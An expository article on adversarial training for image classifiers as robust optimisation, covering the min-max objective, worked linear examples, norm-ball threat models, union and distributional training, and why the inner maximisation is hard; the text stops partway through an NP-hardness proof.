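# Adversarial training as robust optimisation: formulation, guarantees and costs

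## The worst-case training objective

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to withstand small input changes chosen by an opponent to make it fail. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers and later applied it to language models. It is based on one formula from robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics for making decisions that must work even when the data are as unfavourable as possible.

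A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a long list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and the label might be "panda" or the digit 7. What the function does depends on its parameters, written θ. In a neural network these are the weights that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) scores the model on an input whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label. A confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

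$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

D stands for the distribution that the examples come from, and 𝔼 for the average over it.

A model can do very well on this average and still fail on inputs very close to ones it classifies correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. In one case, a network labelled a set of pictures correctly, but labelled all of them "ostrich" after they were altered. Szegedy and colleagues named such altered inputs adversarial examples, and researchers still study them, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

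The formulation limits which changes the opponent can make, because an unrestricted opponent could replace the panda with a cat, and no model could withstand that. The opponent adds a change δ to the input, and the perturbation set S contains every δ that the opponent may use. An adversarial example is an input changed by some δ in S so that the model gets it wrong. S usually contains every δ whose norm is at most some radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the opponent shift every pixel at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, so an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the opponent can spread thinly over the image or concentrate in a few pixels. Adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image makes a change of ℓ∞ norm 0.1 and ℓ2 norm 2.8.

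### Reading the formula from the inside out

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that is now standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For fixed parameters θ and one example (x, y), L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss on the changed input x+δ. The label y stays the same, on the assumption that no change in S alters what the picture shows. The maximum is the highest loss over all δ in S, which is the worst-case loss on that example. The expectation is the average of these worst-case losses over all examples, and the outer minimisation is a search for the parameters that make this average lowest.

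Because the maximum is the inner operation, the opponent chooses δ after the model is fixed and can fit it to that model's weaknesses. The opponent also chooses a separate δ for each example. The objective averages these worst-case losses over all examples rather than taking the loss on the worst example, so a model can have a low overall value and still perform very badly on a small share of inputs.

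The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches for the change to each example that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to lower this worst-case loss. Adversarial training alternates between the two. It finds approximately worst-case versions of the current batch, updates the model on them, then searches again, because the old changes may no longer be the worst ones for the updated model.

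### The linear case

For linear models, the inner maximisation needs no search. A linear classifier with weights w and offset b computes the score w·x + b and predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. If the true label y is also written as +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, equals log(1 + e^(−margin)). This loss always falls as the margin grows, so the change to x that raises the loss most is the one that lowers the margin most.

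Adding δ moves the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum with one term for each coordinate. Under an ℓ∞ limit the opponent can settle each coordinate separately. The best choice is to move coordinate i by the full ε against the sign of y·wᵢ, which costs the margin ε|wᵢ|. Summing over coordinates gives a total loss of margin of ε‖w‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights:

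$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)}\big)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-[\,y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1]}\big)$$

Lecture notes from MIT derive the same shift for a linear model's raw score. For example, with w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) and y = +1, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the model is right, with a loss of 0.371. The ℓ1 norm of w is 3.5. At ε = 0.1, the worst change is δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, to 0.45, and raises the loss to 0.493. Since this is the exact maximum of the loss, the model is still right for every change of that size. The worst change flips the predicted label once ε exceeds 0.8/3.5, or about 0.229.

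*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, for any norm, the margin falls by ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value w·δ can take over all δ of size one. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the example above would lose only 0.229 of margin, because the Euclidean length of w is 2.29.

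Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) first treated this case for adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the ordinary images and 99% after they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink. Their printed formula multiplies the penalty by the label as well, which gives the penalty the wrong sign when y = −1. The version of Ribeiro and colleagues holds for both labels.

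The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that weight decay adds its penalty outside the logarithm, regardless of the model's margins, whereas adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, inside the loss. Its effect therefore shrinks on examples that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin. In the worked example, cutting the margin by 0.35 adds 0.122 to the loss, but the same cut adds less than 0.003 on an example with a margin of 5.

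How much worst-case training changes a linear model depends on the norm. Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, studied ℓ2 limits on data that a linear boundary separates perfectly. Gradient descent on the worst-case loss then tends towards a "robust max-margin" classifier, which keeps training points with larger perturbation radii further from the boundary. If every point has the same radius ε, this classifier has the same boundary as the ordinary maximum-margin one, and it exists only when ε is smaller than the distance from that boundary to the nearest point. Ordinary logistic training would eventually reach the same boundary, so using a single ℓ2 radius does not improve the final classifier in this setting. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, an ℓ∞ limit instead pushes linear regression towards solutions in which many weights are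 exactly zero, much as the Lasso, a standard regression method with an ℓ1 penalty, does.

The linear case is useful because it's exact. The inner maximum has a formula and, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, the outer problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Deep networks have neither property, and it would be a mistake to read the linear case as an explanation of them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) rejects that hypothesis, though it agrees that the sign-based change is the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear model.

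### Why random noise does not do the same job

Training on inputs with random noise drawn from the perturbation set S takes less computation than adversarial training, but it controls only the average loss over S, which can be far below the maximum.

In the three-weight example, random noise raises the loss much less than the worst-case perturbation does. Changing each coordinate by +0.1 or −0.1 at random gives eight equally likely outcomes. Their average loss is 0.377, compared with 0.371 without noise and 0.493 in the worst case. The random changes mostly cancel, and only one of the eight outcomes is the worst case.

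The gap between worst-case and random perturbations grows with dimension. Suppose a linear model has n weights of equal magnitude m, and each input can change by up to ε. An adversary can choose the signs of the changes so that their effects add up to εmn, while the effects of changes of size ε with random signs partly cancel and typically add up to about εm√n. For a 784-pixel image, the worst-case shift is 28 times the typical random one. Drawing more noise and keeping the worst draw doesn't close this gap in practice, because each draw has a one in 2⁷⁸⁴ chance, or roughly one in 10²³⁶, of hitting the worst combination of signs.

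Neural networks show the same pattern in experiments. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each pixel of images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, misclassified 4.3% of the noisy images. Changes found by optimisation, with an average size of 0.065 on the same measure, produced errors on 100%. Goodfellow and colleagues then tested noise as a training method, measuring error rates on images altered by a one-step attack with ε = 0.25. The error rate was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random ±ε noise on every pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform noise between −ε and ε, and 17.9% after training on the attack's own output. The last figure is for the same kind of attack that the network had trained on, so it is weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks,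 but it is strong evidence that training on this attack protects against it much better than training on noise does.

A low worst-case loss over S guarantees a low average loss under any noise that stays within S, because a maximum over S is never below an average over S. The converse fails, since a low average loss under a particular noise distribution can coexist with a high loss at some points in S.

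### Where the formulation came from

Mądry and colleagues trace the worst-case objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in papers of 1939 and 1945 proposed choosing the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. The second player in Wald's game represents ignorance about the state of the world, not an actual opponent. That player moves after seeing the decision, just as the inner maximum here is taken with the model's parameters already fixed.

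Robust optimisation turned this into an engineering discipline, and its standard text is *Robust Optimization* (2009) by Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski. An engineer who solves for the cheapest design may find that a slight error in the measured data makes the solution expensive or even infeasible. Robust optimisation therefore defines an "uncertainty set" of values that the data might really have, and optimises against the worst of them. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) reviews some results from that literature that anticipate the linear case. For instance, fitting a line by least squares against the worst change to the data table of overall size at most γ is equivalent to fitting the original data with a penalty of γ times the length of the coefficient vector.

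Training on adversarial examples began without this theory. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly renewed pool of them into the training data, which helped somewhat, but finding each example took a lot of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single step along the sign of the loss gradient and trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on the changed input. They remarked that this could be viewed as minimising a worst-case error, or as a game against an adversary, though they still trained on the mixture.

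In November 2015 two groups based their training methods on the min-max problem itself. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, wrote the objective as a sum over training examples of the highest loss within a norm limit. They criticised earlier methods as heuristics with no analysis showing that the resulting classifiers were robust. Shaham and colleagues derived nearly the same formula from robust optimisation, with one uncertainty set around each training example. They called the exact inner maximum "intractable in general" and used one gradient step instead.

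The formula was not new in 2017, but Mądry and colleagues added evidence that more could be done with it than in earlier work. They searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed set S after each one. They restarted the search from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image, and the searches ended at many different points with very similar loss values. From this they argued that the inner problem is tractable in practice, at least for gradient-based methods, and that a network trained against PGD should also resist other gradient-based attacks. They conceded that these searches might miss isolated points with much higher loss.

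### What a small value would guarantee

Mądry and colleagues also changed how people understood the formula's purpose. They treated it as a specification that defines which attacks the model must resist. If the value of the objective is small enough, none of those attacks succeeds.

The average worst-case loss limits the share of examples that can be attacked. Huang and colleagues note that if the loss simply counted errors, the objective would be exactly the error rate under worst-case changes. An error count is useless for gradient descent because it stays flat and then jumps, so training uses a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. If the model misclassifies x+δ, some wrong label has at least as much probability as the right one, so the right one has probability at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If the average worst-case loss is ρ, the share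 of examples for which any adversarial example exists within S is therefore at most ρ/0.693. A loss of 0.05 would leave at most about 7% of inputs open to attack within S by any method.

Even the parameters that minimise the worst-case loss may leave it high. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

Even a low measured value does not guarantee that the worst-case loss is low, and much of the later research examines why. The most basic reason is that nobody computes the maximum for a deep network of realistic size during training. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) notes that the adversary can only approximate the worst-case loss. Any δ found by a search gives a loss no higher than the true maximum, so training minimises an underestimate, which can fall to zero while the true maximum stays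 large.

The formula averages the loss over the whole distribution D, but anyone running the method also has to replace that average with one over a finite training set. Huang et al. and Shaham et al. both write their training objectives as sums over such a set. A model can therefore have a tiny worst-case loss around every training image and a large one around images it has never seen.

The guarantee covers only the changes in S. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, for example, can alter many pixels by far more than a typical ε without changing what anyone sees in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes more generally that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model (a statement of what the opponent can do) that the natural variation of data does not imply. Better optimisation can't correct a poor choice of S, since even a perfect solution carries no guarantee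 for changes outside it.

### Clean, empirical and certified accuracy

Researchers cannot compute the exact maximum, so they report several measurements of robustness. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Researchers most want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change in S. For deep networks, they can usually only bound it from above and below.

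The upper bound is empirical robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given battery of attacks. A successful attack settles the matter for that input. A failed attack settles nothing, since a better one might have succeeded, so the figure can only flatter the model. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change in S alters the answer. This figure errs the other way, because a proof method can fail on an input that is in fact safe. For the same model, test set and S:

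$$\text{certified}\ \le\ \text{true robust}\ \le\ \text{empirical robust}\ \le\ \text{clean}$$

The last inequality holds because leaving the input alone is one of the opponent's options.

The upper bound on a model's robust accuracy can vary a good deal with the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps. Each figure is a correct upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, but none rules out a value far below 45.8%, because only a proof can establish a lower bound.

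For a linear model, the two bounds are equal. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) solves the inner maximum exactly in its experiments on adversarial logistic regression, both in training and at test time, so it reports the true robust error. In the three-weight example, the strongest attack at ε = 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.45, which is still positive, so no attack of that size can succeed.

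## Which perturbations the guarantee covers

The exact worst-case formula proves that the three-weight linear classifier withstands every change of up to 0.1 per coordinate. But lowering the first coordinate alone by 0.41 reduces the score from 0.8 to −0.02 and flips the predicted label. The proof is still sound because it doesn't cover changes that large. Any robustness figure, measured or proved, applies to a particular perturbation set S, which someone has to choose before training starts.

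### Norm balls and their radii

For image classifiers, the perturbation set is usually a norm ball, defined by one norm and one radius ε. Besides ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, researchers often use an ℓ1 limit, which caps the total change across all pixels, so the opponent can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it over many. Text has no pixel-like scale, so language models need other kinds of set.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) used the following radii on these images. The other two columns are calculated from them.

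| Norm and radius | Largest equal change to all 3,072 values | Most concentrated change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 0.03 | no value moves by more than 0.03 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.009 | one value moves by 0.5 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 0.004 | twelve values move by 1, the full range |

The ℓ∞ opponent can add a faint texture to the whole image but can't change any pixel by much. The ℓ1 opponent can turn four black pixels white. None of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls contains another. Changing every value by 0.03 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.66 and an ℓ1 norm of 92, far outside the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls. Changing a single value by 0.5 gives a perturbation far outside the ℓ∞ ball.

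The usual ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness steps out of 255 in either direction. For ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, it is 4/255. Despite the smaller radius, an ImageNet attack can make a larger total change, measured in ℓ2 norm, because each image has more values. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels an image has 150,528 values, and changing them all by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 6.1, against 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image changed throughout by 8/255. Both radii are conventions that make results comparable and are not derived from a theorem.

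A guarantee for one radius covers every smaller radius in the same norm, but it carries over to other norms only weakly. No coordinate of δ can exceed the ℓ2 norm of δ, so a proof for ℓ∞ at 8/255 also covers ℓ2 changes of up to 8/255. That is 0.031, about a sixteenth of the ℓ2 radius in the table.

### Just outside the ball

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 and then attacked it at other radii. Its accuracy was at least as high at smaller radii as at 0.3, but dropped sharply at radii slightly above 0.3.

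The objective does not reward robustness beyond the radius, and on MNIST a network can easily become robust only within it. The digits are almost pure black and white, so the network's first layer can cancel changes of 0.3 by pushing each pixel back towards black or white. This stops working when the changes are big enough to move pixels across the threshold between the two. Maini and colleagues found thresholding filters of this kind in the first layer of a network trained against ℓ∞ changes, which would explain the sharp drop.

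Mądry and colleagues also reported that their MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy against ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5, although they had trained it only on ℓ∞ changes. Better attacks contradicted this result. Maini and colleagues trained a network of the same design against the same ℓ∞ radius and tested it with a wider range of attacks, including some that use no gradients. It classified 90.3% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of 0.3, but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks of 2.0 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks of 10. Proofs have the same limitation. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, points out that every certified defence then in existence held for one particular norm ball.

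A much larger radius doesn't help, because S can become too large for any classifier to handle. An opponent who may change each MNIST pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one answer, which is right for roughly a tenth of the digits, so no classifier's true robust accuracy can be much above 10%. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against Shaham and colleagues, whose reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 must have come from testing with a weak attack.

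### Training against several balls at once

If one ball covers too few perturbations, S can be the union of several. For example, the opponent may pick any change that lies in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball, and the worst-case loss is the largest of the three separate maxima. The min-max formula stays the same, but the inner maximisation is harder.

Maini and colleagues compared three ways to run that search. In the "max" method, a separate PGD attack searches each ball, and the model trains on whichever result has the highest loss. The "avg" method trains on all three results, which lowers the sum of the three losses rather than the largest. In both methods, each attack runs without using the others' results.

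Their own algorithm, multi steepest descent, makes the choice at every step. From the current δ it computes three candidate steps:

- the ℓ∞ step moves every coordinate by the same amount, following the sign of the gradient;
- the ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself;
- the ℓ1 step in its pure form puts everything on the coordinate with the largest gradient, though in practice the algorithm spreads it over several coordinates to save time.

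At each step, the search returns each candidate to its own ball, keeps the one with the highest loss, and starts the next step from there. It can therefore begin in the ℓ∞ ball and end with a change that only the ℓ1 ball allows.

The CIFAR-10 results are the percentage of images still classified correctly. "All attacks" counts an image only if it is classified correctly under every attack in every ball. The radii are those given earlier.

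| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Union, "max" | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Union, "avg" | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| Union, multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

On this dataset, protection against the union lowers robustness to any single set at most slightly. Multi steepest descent is 2.7 points less accurate than the ℓ∞ specialist against ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate than the ℓ2 specialist against ℓ2 attacks, but its clean accuracy is nine points below that of the ℓ2 specialist. The 7.9% for ℓ1-only training is not a fair baseline for the ℓ1 column. That model withstood ℓ1 PGD reasonably well but failed against gradient-free attacks, so it had mostly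 learned to resist the attack used in its training.

Union training reduced accuracy against individual attack types more on MNIST. Multi steepest descent reached 58.4% against the union, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg", but its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for the model trained only against ℓ∞. The losses on the other two balls were small, at 1.3 points for ℓ2 and 5 for ℓ1. Thresholding filters probably explain much of the difference. They work very well against ℓ∞ changes and badly against concentrated ones, and Maini and colleagues found fewer of them after union training.

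All these figures are upper bounds, mostly measured on the first 1,000 test images. The comparison between methods also depends on tuning. On MNIST, only a tenth of the settings tried for "max" gave more than 40% accuracy against the union, whereas about 40% of the runs of multi steepest descent gave more than 50%.

A union of balls can still leave out combinations of perturbations from different balls. A faint ℓ∞ texture over the whole image together with one strongly altered pixel is outside all three balls, so even a perfect solution for the union carries no guarantee against it.

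### Moving the whole data distribution

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, gave the opponent a different kind of limit. Instead of a fixed radius around each example, the opponent has one budget for the whole dataset. It may replace the data distribution D with any distribution P that is close enough to D, where closeness means Wasserstein distance. To define that distance, choose a cost c(x′, x) for moving an input from x to x′, such as the squared Euclidean distance. The Wasserstein distance between D and P is the lowest average cost at which one can rearrange D into P. Changing a label costs infinitely much, so the opponent moves only inputs. With budget ρ, the objective is:

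$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,D)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

An adversary whose average perturbation is limited to ρ can leave most images unchanged and concentrate its changes on the few close to the decision boundary. It is at least as strong as an adversary limited to ρ on every example, because perturbations that each stay within ρ also average at most ρ.

The problem looks worse than the original, since the search now runs over distributions. Sinha and colleagues make it manageable by replacing the budget with a price. For a price γ, define

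$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)=\sup_{x'}\big[L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big]$$

This is the most the opponent can gain on one example after paying γ for each unit of cost. Suppose P is any distribution within the budget. By definition, the loss at each moved point is at most φ_γ at the original point plus γ times the cost of that move. Averaging over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_D[\phi_\gamma]$$

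for every γ. A duality theorem adds that the best choice of γ turns the bound for the worst P into an equality. The search over distributions thus splits into a separate search for each example, and training minimises the average of φ_γ at a fixed γ.

Each search is easy if the penalty weight γ is large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most β, so the loss has upward curvature of at most β, and let the penalty be γ times half the squared distance. Subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of γ. If γ is greater than β, the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, and plain gradient ascent will find it.

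A one-dimensional example shows why this condition matters. Suppose the loss rises by d + d² when the input moves a distance d, so that β = 2, and the opponent incurs a penalty of γd²/2. At γ = 12 the opponent maximises d + d² − 6d², so it moves 0.1 for a net gain of 0.05. At γ = 3 it moves a full unit for a net gain of 0.5. At γ = 2 the quadratic terms cancel, and the opponent can gain without limit by moving further. Concavity therefore requires a large enough γ, and a larger γ corresponds to a smaller perturbation budget. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this and claim guarantees only for small to moderate amounts of robustness.

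The loss must also be smooth in the input, which rules out the ReLU, a very common activation function with a kink at zero. Finding the worst perturbation for ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Sinha and colleagues used the exponential linear unit, a smooth substitute.

Their certificate applies the inequality to training data. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability, for every θ, ρ and γ at once,

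$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,D)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[L]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\text{error}$$

The error term accounts for having n training examples instead of the whole distribution. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average cost that the opponent incurs on the training set under penalty γ. Unlike the result of a failed attack, the bound applies to every distribution within the budget, including ones that no attack has tried.

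In practice the certificate is weaker than it looks. The error term shrinks as n grows but increases with the complexity of the model, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use. Their plots of the certificate leave it out. Applying the inequality directly to a labelled test set avoids the term, but the resulting bound covers only the average worst-case loss over those images, not new ones. The bound also needs the true value of φ_γ. In the MNIST experiment the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training examples, so for the other 2% there was no assurance that the computed value was the true one.

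On MNIST, every method in the comparison kept at least 99% clean accuracy. The distributional method was the most robust against small PGD attacks but did worse than ordinary adversarial training against large ones. Training with it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other kinds of adversarial training.

In *On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2023) later studied the same game with a penalty for moving the data instead of a limit on how far it can move. The learner chooses a distribution over model parameters while the opponent moves the data, and both sides are simulated as clouds of points that follow their gradients. Assuming smooth, bounded functions and certain other conditions, they prove that the equations describing very large clouds lead to an approximate equilibrium, where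 neither side could gain much by changing its choice alone.

### Whether the label survives

All these formulations keep the label y fixed while the input changes. If a change in S turns an image of a horse into an image of a dog, the objective penalises the model for predicting "dog".

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 at the customary radius of 8/255. Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks commonly used to test image classifiers. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then labelled the altered versions of the 2,629 images the network misclassified, and rated their confidence in each label as low or high. The three people later labelled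 the unaltered versions as well.

The researchers called an altered image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the humans agreed on the same wrong class. The rest did not clearly show anything.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole benchmark, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. That gives the three humans an average of 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 of the 2,629 correctly, or 85.31% overall on the same assumption. Their extrapolation of accuracy with model size and data also levels off at around 90%, and they argue that invalid images explain both limits. After they removed the 727 images from the test set, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the human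 estimate to 96.46%.

Three people are a small panel for such a large claim, and all three belonged to the team and already knew the dataset. They labelled batches of 100 images at home or in the office, without the extensive training that some human studies give. Bartoldson and colleagues list the panel's size as a limitation. The assumption about the 7,371 images can only raise the human estimate, but some of the pictures were hard even before they were altered, which lowers it. Human accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, which implies that the judges also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The perturbation therefore can't account for the whole shortfall. The attacks targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how robust people are. An opponent who could optimise against human vision might fool them more often.

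The corrected score of 79.49% is probably too high. An attack looks for any change that fools the network, whether or not a person could still recognise the picture. For some of the 727 images, S may contain another change that fools the network but leaves the picture recognisable, and those images should count as failures.

Even so, the study is good evidence that 8/255 is too large a radius for some CIFAR-10 images. The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after the ten-step attack they used in training, but the model still had to label it "horse". They measured the share of invalid images on one dataset at one radius, and it could be quite different elsewhere.

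### Whether real attackers stay inside the ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty defence papers claiming to improve security gave the attacker a random example from the data to change within a small norm ball, and they asked who would attack under those rules.

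Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what each needs to preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but can crop the video or film it off a television. Someone on a blocklist who wants to get past a face-recognition camera can wear any disguise that doesn't make the guards suspicious. A spammer only has to deliver the advertisement and can compose the image from scratch, so there is no original image to compare it with. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-unlock camera anything. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

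The common example of a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car does poorly on this test. An attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues add that norm balls are a poor model even of changes that people can't see. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel or rotating it slightly usually moves it far outside the ball. Images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously damaged. A norm ball therefore leaves out many harmless-looking changes and, judging by the later human study, can include some that destroy the content. Mądry and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in 2017, when they called better notions of perceptual similarity an important research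 direction.

Defenders of norm balls can argue that the ball is a necessary test but not a sufficient one. Mądry and colleagues describe robustness to such well-defined attacks as a "stepping stone" towards fully resistant models. If an attacker's options include everything in S, the worst-case loss over those options is at least as high as the worst-case loss over S, so a model that fails on S also fails against that attacker. A precise S also makes claims testable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the limits specified for that defence. If a model is claimed to be robust to ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack that exceeds this limit is useful evidence that the model may have limited practical value, but it doesn't refute the claim.

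The reply holds only for attackers who can make every change in the ball. The video pirate can alter every pixel slightly as well as crop the frame, so a filter that fails inside the ball will fail against the pirate. Someone with a can of spray paint cannot set each pixel of a car's camera image separately, and a malware author has to keep the program working. Neither can make every change in the ball, so a model's failure inside it shows little about whether their attacks would succeed. Invalid images in the ball weaken the test further, because misclassifying them is not a fault in the model.

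None of this shows that a model robust within a norm ball is secure, so Gilmer and colleagues' objection to that claim stands. They also question whether the protection is worth a loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. For example, they do not think a stop-sign classifier is obviously better if it resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

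## Finding the worst perturbation

For every example in every batch, training needs the perturbation δ in the chosen set S that raises the loss most. There is no formula for this δ when the model is a deep network, so training searches for it with a few gradient steps.

### Why no efficient exact method exists

The loss of a deep network is not concave in δ, so gradient ascent may miss its highest point. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a fixed function turns the logits into probabilities. Most image classifiers contain many ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In a region where no unit switches between these two states, the logits are linear in the input and the cross-entropy is convex in δ, so its high points lie at the region's edges. A new region begins wherever a unit switches, so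 n units can create up to 2ⁿ regions, and the highest loss could be in any of those that S touches.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that meets one list of linear constraints produces an output that meets another. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts adversarial robustness among the properties that fit this form. An efficient method for this general problem would also efficiently solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

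The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. In a slightly simplified version of the proof, the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. For the clause above, it computes

$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-[a+b+(1-c)]\big)$$

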